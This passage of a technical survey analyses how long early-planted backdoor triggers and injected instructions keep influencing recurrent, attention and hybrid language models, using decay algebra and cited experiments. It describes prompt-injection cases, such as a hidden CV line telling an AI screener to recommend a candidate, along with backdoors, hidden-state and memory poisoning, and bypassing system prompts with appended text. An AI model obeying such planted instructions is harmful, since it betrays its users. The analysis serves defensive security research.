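# Persistence of early-planted triggers and instructions in recurrent and hybrid models

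## How recurrent, attention and hybrid models carry earlier text forward

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it uses information from earlier ones. Recurrent models keep that information in a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that a layer updates at each token and passes to the next step. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, keep a separate record of every earlier token and use those records to produce each new one. Hybrid models contain layers of both kinds. How a model carries earlier text forward matters for security because an attacker can place text early in the input, or train the model to react to a chosen pattern there, and rely on the effect lasting until the model does something consequential. The question is whether such an early input keeps its influence longer in a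 recurrent state than in a transformer.

An early trigger or instruction could plausibly either persist in a recurrent layer's state or fade from it. The state is the layer's only record of earlier text, every later output of the layer depends on it, and nothing in it marks which token a given number came from. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025), which describes software for running hybrid models, adds that the state changes in place, so the software cannot roll it back to what it was a few tokens earlier. Anything that enters the state might therefore stay there. But the state is also small, and every token rewrites it. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a large hybrid model of that name, remarks that older recurrent networks struggle with long-distance relationships, which their state captures only to a limited extent. A transformer, by contrast, can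 go back to its record of the first token. Whether early text persists in a recurrent state depends largely on the rule for updating that state, and the rules in use differ considerably.

### Recurrent layers

In the simplest recurrent network the new state is a function of the current input and the previous state, and old content fades exponentially. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to combat this. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, who trained LSTM agents with hidden behaviour, set out its equations. The network keeps a cell state c and an output h. At step t it computes three gates from the current input xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The cell and the output then become

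cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the W's and b are learned in training. The forget gate f scales the old content, the input gate i scales the new, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell shows in the output. Suppose that for one entry f stays at 1 and i at 0. The entry then passes from step to step unchanged, for as long as the gates hold those values. If o is 0 as well, the entry has no effect on the output in the meantime. An LSTM can thus in principle carry a value silently for a long time and release it later, provided that training has produced gates that behave this way.

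The forget gate is one example of a *decay factor*: the number, usually between 0 and 1, by which a step multiplies the old content of a state channel. Decay factors also appear in *state-space models* (SSMs), which are recurrent models with a linear update rule. The SSM that matters most here is Mamba, which Gu and Dao designed for language. In the notation of Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, its rule is

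hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here h is the state, x the representation of the current token and y the layer's output. The coefficients change from token to token. Mamba computes a positive step size Δₜ from the current token and sets Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is a diagonal matrix fixed after training. Bₜ also depends on Δₜ, so Δₜ controls both how much of its state a channel keeps and how much of the current input it takes in.

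For example, in a single channel with A = −1, the decay factor is exp(−Δₜ), and the new input enters with weight 1 − exp(−Δₜ), times a learned coefficient. A token with a step size of 0.01 leaves 99 per cent of the old content in place and writes almost nothing. With a step size of 2, about 13.5 per cent of the old content survives and the new input enters with a weight of 0.865, times the same coefficient. Text can therefore leave the channel almost unchanged or nearly clear it, depending on what the text is. Le Mercier and colleagues used this property to build attacks that overwrite the state. Mamba-2, the successor, has the same structure but uses a single decay factor for each head, where a head is one of several copies of the mechanism that run in parallel within a layer.

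Mamba is easier to analyse than an LSTM because its state update is linear. In an LSTM, the previous output feeds back into the gates, so an early input can alter how the same layer treats everything after it. Within one Mamba layer, the update coefficients depend only on the current token's representation. An early token's contribution to the state is multiplied by each later decay factor, and the product determines how fast the token fades. In a stack of layers, early tokens can still affect the coefficients of upper layers, because the representations those layers receive already reflect the states of the layers below.

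Another family, *linear attention*, arranges the state as a matrix. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write its members in a common notation. From each token the layer computes three vectors: a key k, a value v and a query q. It stores the value under the key by adding their outer product to the matrix S, and it reads the matrix with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

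The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The matrix works like a lookup table whose addresses overlap. This plain version never removes an entry, so an old entry becomes unreadable only because later entries accumulate and overlap with it.

Newer versions remove things on purpose. Mamba-2, written this way, multiplies the whole matrix by a decay factor αₜ before each write. DeltaNet reads out what the matrix currently holds under the new key and subtracts it before writing. Gated DeltaNet does both:

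Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

For a key of length 1, β = 1 replaces whatever the matrix held under that key, and β = 0 leaves it alone. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each channel of the key its own decay factor, and Gated DeltaNet-2 splits β into one gate for erasing and another for writing. If planted text is stored under a key that resembles the keys of later tokens, newer associations will soon overwrite it. If later keys hardly resemble its key, it avoids the targeted erasure and fades only through α. This is an inference from the algebra, which doesn't show which keys a trained model would assign to an attacker's sentence.

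These states are small. The newsletter codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, describes the KDA state in one current model as a 128×128 matrix, which holds 16,384 numbers however many tokens the model has read. An ordinary attention head of the same width would store 256 numbers per token, so it would hold as many numbers after 64 tokens.

### Attention and the KV cache

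An attention layer in a transformer also computes a key, a value and a query for each token, but it stores all the keys and values in a *KV cache* instead of merging them into one matrix. To process a new token, the layer compares the token's query with every stored key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

An attention layer's cache does not decay, so the first token's entry is unchanged after a hundred thousand more tokens. Its attention weight does change, because a growing number of entries share a fixed total. An early instruction can therefore lose almost all its influence, then regain it in full when a later query matches its key. By contrast, once a recurrent layer's state has lost the content, no later query can recover it.

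This exactness takes a lot of memory. Lieber and colleagues report that at 256,000 tokens, the KV cache takes up 128 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 32 gigabytes for Mixtral, a later transformer. The memory needed for long caches is the main reason developers returned to recurrence.

Cache and state also differ in what an operator can remove from them. According to PyTorch, the software allots cache space token by token but keeps one state for the whole request. An operator can delete the cache entries of a suspicious passage, but some of its influence remains because, in every layer above the lowest, the keys and values of later tokens come from representations that have already drawn on the passage. Removing that influence requires recomputing the later tokens' entries too. To remove the passage from a recurrent state, the software must restore a copy saved before the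 passage arrived or process the text again without it.

### Hybrid models

Developers interleave recurrent and attention layers because a finite state limits recall and a full cache takes a lot of memory. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in 2024, has four blocks of eight layers, each with one attention layer and seven recurrent Mamba layers. Its KV cache at 256,000 tokens takes 4 gigabytes, an eighth of Mixtral's. Lieber and colleagues also gave it a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve a simple statement placed somewhere in a very long text. Jamba performed excellently at up to 256,000 tokens with only four attention layers. A mostly recurrent hybrid may therefore still have nearly exact access to something it read long ago.

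The largest openly available models now include hybrids. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a hybrid of Mamba and attention with 550 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Models in its family use attention in only a few layers, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger. The company's own announcement, Kimi (2026), gives it 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window (the longest text the model can take in) of one million tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 93 layers, of which 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention.

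Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. It keeps the 69 recurrent layers but makes the 24 attention layers sparse. Raschka explains that for each query, a learned indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. Positions it skips can still be selected at the next step. An early instruction that the indexer skips can still affect the current token through the recurrent layers, or through later tokens that absorbed some of it. What the recurrent state retains therefore matters more in practice than it would if every attention layer read all the earlier text.

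There are also small hybrids, which are better suited to controlled experiments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026. Each is 80 per cent Gated DeltaNet layers and 20 per cent full attention layers. The institute also published the training data and intermediate checkpoints, which would let an outsider follow how a tendency to hold on to early text develops during training.

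### Backdoors and injected instructions

Attackers can plant influence in the model or in its input. A *backdoor* is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is in the input. Yang and colleagues cite a traffic-sign classifier that Gu and co-workers trained in 2017 to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever it had a particular sticker on it. The classifier read signs without the sticker normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The attacker might be a contractor who trains the model or someone who uploads it for others to download. In the earlier work that Yang and colleagues survey, the bad behaviour stopped as soon as the trigger left the input. They wanted to create an agent that sees the trigger briefly and keeps misbehaving after it is gone.

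*Prompt injection* needs no access to training. The attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them even though they did not come from its user. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling any AI screener to recommend the candidate. Le Mercier and colleagues point to reports of scientific papers containing such lines, which are a hazard for tools that summarise the literature. Writers on prompt attacks also use "trigger" for the text that sets off the attack, and "payload" for the request that the attacker wants carried out.

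Someone who trains the model can shape its update rule, for instance by rewarding an LSTM for holding one entry of its cell constant after the trigger appears, whereas someone who only writes text has to work with a rule trained for other purposes. A backdoor that survives for a thousand steps therefore shows that the architecture *can* retain a planted signal for that long, but not that an unmodified model will retain a sentence planted in its input.

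For both kinds of attack, researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 80 of 100 doctored CVs get their recommendation, the rate is 80 per cent. This figure means little without the rate at which the model recommends the same candidates when their CVs haven't been doctored. It also measures the attack's strength at only one distance between the planted input and the decision, so to measure persistence, researchers have to repeat the test with more and more text between the two.

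Agents built on any architecture can also carry earlier text forward by keeping notes in an external memory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, used ordinary conversation to plant notes for agents to store and retrieve later, with success rates of up to 0.95.

### Three kinds of persistence

"Lasting longer" can mean several things, and an architecture may do well on one and badly on another. *Persistence over distance* is influence that remains after many further tokens or steps, with the planted text still in the input history. For example, a hidden line on the first page of a contract might still affect the assistant's summary two hundred pages later. A recurrent model's small state makes this kind of persistence less likely, while a transformer's unchanging record of earlier text makes it more likely.

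*Persistence after removal* is influence that remains once the planted input is out of view, masked or deleted. For example, a delivery robot passes a sticker on a lamp post and, three streets later, is still heading for the wrong address because of it. This could happen with a recurrent model, whose state can retain the sticker's effect after the image changes, but not with a model that uses only the current camera image. The comparison with a transformer depends on what the operator removes. If the operator deletes a passage from the transformer's text and recomputes the cache, the passage can affect later output only through what the model wrote under its influence. If the operator deletes the passage but lets a recurrent model continue from its old state, that state still contains whatever it absorbed from the passage.

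*Persistence against correction* is a planted input's continued influence after the model is told to disregard it. For example, a user notices a hidden instruction in an email and tells the assistant to ignore it, but the next reply follows it anyway. In a transformer, a correction adds new entries beside the old ones without deleting them, and the outcome depends on how the model weighs them against each other. A recurrent layer processes the correction with the same update rule it applied to the planted text, which may overwrite the planted content or leave it largely intact. If an attack has already pushed the user's original request out of the state, telling the model to disregard the attack will not restore that request.

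## How fast an early token's influence fades

In a single recurrent layer, persistence over distance comes down to repeated multiplication. Take Mamba's update, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and start from an empty state. The first token enters as B₁x₁. The second step multiplies this by A₂ and adds B₂x₂. The third multiplies everything by A₃ and adds B₃x₃, which gives

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

After t tokens, the contribution of token j is

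(AₜAₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼxⱼ

How much of an early token remains depends on how strongly the layer wrote it and on the product of the decay factors at later steps.

### Decay and dilution in numbers

Suppose every factor in a channel equals a. After n further tokens, a fraction aⁿ of a token's contribution remains, so the contribution halves every ln 2 / (−ln a) tokens. This half-life is about 69 tokens for a = 0.99, 693 for 0.999 and 6,931 for 0.9999, so each extra nine multiplies it by about ten. The contribution fades gradually, with no cutoff. *Naju* (2026), which proposes a new SSM, gives the example of a factor of 0.999, which leaves 36.8 per cent after 1,000 steps and 13.5 per cent after 2,000.

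For attention, suppose that one token's key matches the current query with a score s points above the scores of m other tokens, which all score the same. The softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the matching token gets a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + m)

For s = 8, eˢ is about 2,981, so the weight is about 0.75 among 1,000 other tokens, 0.23 among 10,000 and 0.03 among 100,000.

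| Further tokens | State, a = 0.99 | State, a = 0.999 | State, a = 0.9999 | Attention, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |

The state columns give the fraction of the original contribution that survives, while the attention column gives a share of the layer's output. Comparing a state cell directly with an attention cell therefore means little, but the shapes of the curves can be compared. A slow channel can retain a token very well for thousands of tokens, but it decays exponentially. The attention weight falls only in proportion to 1/m once m is large, so the channel's curve eventually drops below the attention curve, however close a is to 1.

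Attention can also restore an early token's lost weight if a later query matches the token better, which raises its score advantage over competing tokens. If that advantage rises by 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10), the token keeps its weight among ten times as many competitors. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length for the token to hold a fixed share.

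Measured attention weights follow the toy formula fairly well in at least one setting. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a target token's weight as 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r), where L is the length and r is the average exponentiated score of the other positions relative to the target. Setting r = e⁻ˢ gives the formula above. Curves of this shape fit the weights of trained models with an R² between 0.91 and 0.94. *LaPA²* (2025) treats a whole prefix the same way. If the prefix and the later text score similarly on average, the prefix's total share of attention falls in inverse proportion to the length, whether it holds a developer's instructions or an attacker's.

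Both calculations are simplified. In a real channel, the decay factor varies from token to token, channels differ enormously, and the readout Cₜ can ignore or amplify a channel. In attention, some tokens compete more strongly than others. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the retrieval loss that grows with length to rival passages and a smaller part to neutral text. Neutral filler after a planted instruction might therefore dilute it less than the toy formula predicts, and a few competing instructions might dilute it more. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a design that counteracts dilution directly by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of tokens.

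Neither calculation accounts for depth. In a stack of layers, a later token can pick up information from an early one and pass it to the next layer, where its decay starts over from the later position. The model's own output also renews an early instruction's influence, because a model that has begun to follow the instruction generates text that reflects it and then takes that text as input.

### Later text sets the rate of forgetting

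Mamba's decay factor is exp(ΔₜA), where Δₜ is the step size. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so with A = −1 the surviving fraction of token j is

exp(−(Δⱼ₊₁ + Δⱼ₊₂ + ⋯ + Δₜ))

The number of later tokens affects this expression only through the sum. A thousand tokens with a step size of 0.001 remove 63 per cent of the content, and so does one token with a step size of 1. How long an early token lasts in such a channel therefore cannot be determined without knowing the text that follows.

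Gu and Dao intended this. In *Mamba* (2023), which introduced the architecture, they explain that fillers such as "um" should get a step size near zero and the boundary between two unrelated documents should get a large one. They also prove that, for a state of one number with A = −1, the update reduces to the kind of gate older recurrent networks use. Le Mercier and colleagues' attacks exploit the same mechanism.

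Before training, memories are short. Gu and Dao initialise the fixed part of the step size between 0.001 and 0.1 and the entries of A at −1, −2, −3 and so on. Without the input-dependent part of the step size, the slowest-decaying entries start with a half-life of 693 tokens, and an entry with A = −1 and a step size of 0.1 starts with a half-life of about 7.

Training can greatly extend how long an early token's influence lasts. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It still answered perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens. For half of a stored value to survive that long in a channel with A = −1, the step sizes must average less than 7 × 10⁻⁷. The experiment shows that the update rule permits retention this long, but the vocabulary had only 16 tokens and the model was trained on no other task. A model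 trained on ordinary text has to select what to keep from thousands of candidates.

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba synthetic sequences of 64 tokens in which one token recurred every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions. The average step size was smallest when the token recurred most often, so repetitive text slowed forgetting. But early positions contributed more to the final state in the random sequences, where step sizes were larger, so one cannot infer a strong early trace from slow forgetting alone. Early positions may have contributed more there because a larger step size also writes each token in more strongly, which could outweigh the faster decay.

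### Evidence that early input fades

The general result comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. They define the influence score of position s on position t as |∂yₜ/∂xₛ|, the amount by which a small change to the input at s alters the output at t. Their recency theorem applies to a layer whose decay matrices are diagonal with all entries strictly between 0 and 1, and whose coefficients vary smoothly with the input. In such a layer the score is at most a constant times

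exp(−κ(t − s))

where κ is of the order of log(1/A_max) and A_max is the largest decay factor in the layer. Mamba's token-dependent step size doesn't escape the bound, although it can push A_max closer to 1.

The theorem gives an upper limit on influence within one layer, and that limit depends on A_max, the largest decay factor, which the slowest channel sets. If A_max is 0.9999, the limit halves only every 6,931 tokens. The theorem by itself therefore allows very long memory, and the actual speed of decay has to be measured. Wang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the influence score against distance and found a roughly straight downward line in Mamba models of several sizes, both at initialisation and throughout training. Because the decay is present before training, the models don't learn it solely from the statistics of language.

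The theorem as stated does not cover Gated DeltaNet, whose update matrix α(I − βkkᵀ) is not diagonal, but a similar limit follows from the algebra. For a key of length 1 and β between 0 and 1, the erasing term I − βkkᵀ cannot enlarge what it multiplies, so the stored content fades at least as fast as the product of the α's.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well Mamba-Codestral-7B, a recurrent model, and Mistral-7B, a transformer, retrieve a statement placed in a long text (a needle-in-a-haystack test). Mistral's accuracy was stable wherever the statement appeared, but Mamba-Codestral did better when the statement was near the end than near the beginning.

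A second experiment measured influence more directly, because the model did not have to repeat anything. The researchers trained classifiers on small pictures, each flattened into a sequence of 1,024 pixel tokens, and then corrupted either the first or the last 32 tokens with noise. Corrupting the last 32 cut Mamba's accuracy by 81 per cent, from 0.674 to 0.126, while corrupting the first 32 cut it by 2.3 per cent. The transformer showed the reverse pattern, losing 8 per cent for the last tokens and 23 per cent for the first.

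Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could therefore bypass a system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the input, by appending text at the end. By the same reasoning, an attacker's text at the start would have little influence on a recurrent model. But the classifiers tested here processed images and answered right after the last pixel, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose fixing one channel's decay factor at exactly 1, in which case the theorem would no longer apply to that channel.

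Results were similar at short range in a small language model. *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) counts a token as forgotten once it contributes less than a thousandth to the final state. In chunks of 512 tokens, the tokens not forgotten were mostly the latest 256 or so.

Learned prefixes offer another test. Prompt Tuning and Prefix-Tuning adapt a frozen model by training a few artificial tokens to place before every input. In transformers, earlier work found that such tokens do about equally well at the beginning and at the end. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, show why a recurrent layer is different. With a constant decay matrix A, a prefix changes the state at step t by exactly

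Aᵗ h_prefix

where h_prefix is the state that the prefix leaves behind. The prefix is thus equivalent to a different initial state, and every further token shrinks its effect. Kang and colleagues infer that position matters greatly in SSMs, and that a suffix fades in the same way once the model generates further text. They argue this from the equations and did not compare prefixes with suffixes experimentally.

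Kang and colleagues compared three ways of adapting a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters on Spider, a test of turning English questions into database queries. Prefix-Tuning reached 39.7 per cent accuracy, and training the initial state directly reached 51.8 per cent. Adding a learned offset at every step, with the same number of trained parameters, reached 57.4 per cent. Fading cannot explain the gap between the first two figures, because a trained initial state fades just as a prefix does. The 5.6-point gap between the last two is a better estimate of how much fading reduces accuracy, and the initial state still achieved nine-tenths of the offset's accuracy. On a dialogue-summarising task with Mamba-2, the initial state scored slightly higher than the full offset. Each experiment was run only once.

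How well early text is retained also depends on its content. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct a passage from Mamba's state at the end of it. For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. At 256 tokens, the reconstructions left out 50.8 per cent of the numbers in the passages, against 22.7 per cent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The kinds of token that Mamba lost most tended to be rare in its training data. An instruction in everyday words may therefore outlast an account number planted next to it. The paper's text and one of its figure captions disagree on whether early or late positions have more errors, so it is weaker evidence about which positions Mamba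 forgets than about which kinds of token.

### Evidence that early input stays

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite problem in the Mamba-2 models of the time. For each head, they multiplied the decay factors applied to the first token. After 8,000 tokens, three of the first eight heads in one layer retained more than 99.7% of the first token, an average factor of about 0.9999996 per token. If that rate held, the half-life would be more than 1.8 million tokens.

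Such retention was harmful. Chen and colleagues hid a five-digit passkey in a long text and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect within 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000, they did poorly or failed completely even when the passkey was very recent, which simple forgetting of old text would not explain.

To retrieve what token s stored, the layer queries the state with a vector that matches Bₛ. The result is the stored value, scaled by its remaining strength, plus a contribution from every other token whose B vector overlaps with the query. These contributions add little error when the state holds few tokens, but when thousands remain at nearly full strength, their sum outweighs the stored value. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by making the models forget more, without retraining. They multiplied each decay factor by 0.9999 and each write by 0.75. Performance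 then degraded less on long texts but was somewhat worse on short ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models had not learned to forget because their training texts were too short to fill the state. When they trained a model with 370 million parameters from scratch on 512-token sequences, early checkpoints forgot older text and handled long inputs. Later checkpoints retained more and did better within 512 tokens, but failed on longer inputs. The minimum training length at which a model learned to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state. With longer training sequences, a model of the same size could retrieve the passkey almost perfectly from 256,000 tokens. The failure was therefore specific to particular training runs. Chen and colleagues did not study models that erase by key, such as Gated DeltaNet.

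Airlangga and colleagues looked for the channels that help Falcon Mamba 7B remember early facts and tested their effect on recall. They gave the model lists of 8 to 128 three-word facts and asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was highest for facts at the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle. They then multiplied each channel's decay factors over the whole list and selected the channels in which more than 70 per cent of the entries kept at least 0.7 of their content. These channels were few and concentrated in certain layers. Disrupting them at the position of the first fact sharply reduced recall of that fact, while disrupting an equal number of random channels had little effect.

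The first tokens may also have an advantage because the state is empty when they arrive. When Airlangga and colleagues started one layer's state from random values instead of zeros, recall of the middle improved. These effects all appeared within a few hundred tokens. Inserting random text before the question lowered accuracy at every position.

### Stored, retrieved and influential

These findings are consistent if different channels of the state decay at different rates. For example, if 99 channels in a layer had a half-life of 69 tokens and one had a half-life of a million, the layer's average influence curve would fall steeply, as Wang and colleagues measured. Yet after 8,000 tokens the slow channel would still hold more than 99 per cent of what the first token wrote there. The recency theorem allows this because its limit is set by the largest decay factor. Decay and interference produce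 the same wrong answer, so we cannot tell from a failed retrieval which one caused it.

The content may also never have entered the state properly. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a person's name, then a long phone book, and then asked for that person's ten-digit number. Because the name comes first, the model needs to store only one entry, so a small state should be enough, but the models still did badly on long phone books. Adding a one-word label to the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on the longest lists.

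The label improved retrieval by changing the step sizes. Yarden and colleagues ran the model on both versions of the phone book, copied the step sizes of the ten digit tokens from the labelled run into the unlabelled one, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose almost to the labelled level. Copying them the other way lowered it to the unlabelled level. Scaling up the step sizes of those ten tokens made retrieval nearly perfect, and scaling them down nearly abolished it.

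Without the label, the relevant information became available too late in the model's layers. A layer computes its step size from the current token's representation alone, so that representation must already encode that this is the entry in question. A simple classifier could detect this after one or two layers when the label was present. Without the label, detection took nearly ten layers to reach its full level, and the step sizes lagged by several more. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already updated their states.

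This suggests that local wording affects how strongly planted text enters the state, possibly as much as distance affects how long it stays. Yarden and colleagues tested only phone-book lookups and a variant with professions, so it is still unknown whether instructions behave the same way.

Information that a model cannot retrieve may still affect what it does. Suppose that 8,192 tokens each store a value of equal size under a random key of 128 numbers, and that nothing decays. Reading with one token's key returns its value at full strength, plus interference from the other tokens about √(8,192/128) = 8 times as large. Retrieval fails, but removing the token's contribution would still change the output.

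Influence also requires much less precision than recall. A model must pick one of 100,000 possibilities to report a five-digit passkey, but it needs only a push in one of two directions to lean towards complying or refusing, or towards one language over another. If many tokens of a planted passage push the same way, their effects add up while unrelated interference partly cancels. This is an inference from the structure of the state. A retrieval benchmark would not detect such an effect.

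*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) came closer to measuring an early token's influence. Its metric, Effective Remembrance, compares a model's next-token probabilities after reading the whole text with those after reading only the part after position t. A value of 0 means the earlier part makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum. For a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters that had read 8,192 tokens, the value was high even when they removed only the earliest tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give the model's training length as 2,048 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues give 8,000 for the official Mamba-2 models. Both groups found that these models retained the start of a text too strongly.

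A high value does not prove that the content of the opening mattered. Removing the opening also makes the model start later from an empty state, so the metric combines the effect of what the early tokens contained with the effect of the state having processed more text than it was trained for. Replacing the opening with a different one of equal length would separate these effects, and is the relevant comparison for planted instructions.

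The dependence is also easy to reduce. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training for 500 steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training budget, and started most sequences from the model's final state after an unrelated text. Distant tokens then had much less effect on the next-token probabilities, and the model became better at tasks that required information from far back. An opening passage can therefore influence two models with the same architecture to very different degrees.

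## How long early instructions last in transformers

A transformer keeps every earlier token in its cache, but an instruction at the start of a conversation can stop affecting its replies. How soon this happens is the baseline for any claim about recurrent models. A planted sentence that still influences a Mamba model after 5,000 tokens is notable only if a comparable transformer would have stopped responding to it by then.

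### What remains when the later text is the same

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) added the same human-written passage after both prompts in a pair, then compared the model's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) at each token of the passage. Because the passage is identical, any remaining difference comes from the prompt. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset, and "forgetting the prompt" means that the offset shrinks. The theorem's name comes from physics, where a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

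In trained models, the offset t tokens after the prompt was roughly proportional to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. A tenfold increase in distance therefore shrank the offset by a factor of 3.5 to 5. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages ran to about 2,000 tokens. Prompts that differed more produced a larger initial offset, but it faded at nearly the same rate. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

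An early token can reach a later one directly, when the later token attends to it, or by relay, when the later token attends to intermediate tokens that have already absorbed some of it. Let δₗ(i) be the offset after layer l at the i-th token of the shared passage, and P the length of the prompt. Xiang proves that

δₗ(i) ≤ K₁ δₗ₋₁(i) + (K₂ / i) [δₗ₋₁(1) + ⋯ + δₗ₋₁(i)] + K₃ P / i

where the K's depend only on the model. The last term is the direct route, which weakens through dilution. The middle term is relay, an average over the offsets of all the passage's tokens so far. In the first layer the passage's tokens are still identical in both runs, so only the direct term is present and the offset is at most of order P/i. Averaging P/j over the first i tokens gives about P ln i / i, so the second layer can add a factor of ln i, and so can each layer after it. For a model with L layers, the final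 offset is at most

C · P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

which tends to zero as t grows.

The theorem applies to transformers with ordinary softmax attention that normalise their vectors before each attention and feed-forward step, which keeps the attention scores within fixed bounds. The vectors must also not come too close to zero length, because normalising them would then magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked this condition on the sequences measured but did not prove it in general. The theorem excludes recurrent states, linear attention, sliding-window attention and designs that scale up the scores as the text grows, so it does not apply to hybrid models. By the same reasoning, it would not cover the sparse attention layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which attend to at most 2,048 positions at a time, however long the text is.

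The bound is not useful at practical lengths, even for the models it covers. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P times e^Δ, where P is the prompt length and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, so for a 28-token prompt t would have to be well over half a billion tokens. The measured exponents neither follow from the theorem nor contradict it, and the evidence that transformers forget at ordinary lengths comes from the experiments.

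In one of those experiments, Xiang tested whether dilution causes the forgetting by raising the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the length. This would cancel dilution exactly if attention were uniform. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, whereas the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. Dilution therefore accounts for much of the forgetting, although the boost also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 16 per cent.

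Training made these transformers forget faster. In the same layer, α was about 0.36 before training and 0.66 after. Untrained networks passed most of the late offset along by relay, and the relayed part hardly faded. Relay began to weaken somewhere between 0.3 billion and 1 billion training tokens. All the models measured had only been pretrained, so it is unknown whether later training on instructions and dialogue slows the forgetting again.

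### Instructions that survive in the output

In normal use, the model writes the later text under the prompt's influence, so that text isn't fixed. Xiang therefore let two models generate freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short window of output which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.84 for Pythia-160m (chance is 0.5). Yet when the later text was fixed, the offset between an English prompt and its French translation faded almost as fast as the offset from a one-word change.

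The effect probably lasts because the model's own output renews the prompt's influence. Once the first few words are French, the model is continuing a French text, whether or not any trace of the prompt remains in its hidden states. The effect isn't permanent, since between 4 and 11 of the 32 outputs per scene switched language in Qwen. The experiment was preliminary and used three scenes.

Xiang also gave instruction-tuned models a system prompt telling them to answer only in French. Over 2,048 generated tokens, 31 per cent of the outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct were entirely in French. Moderately boosting the attention scores of the system prompt raised this to 94 per cent. In the 1.5B model, the boost raised the share from 84 per cent to between 94 and 100. However, it also raised the share of the 1.5B model's outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from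 19 per cent to between 56 and 69.

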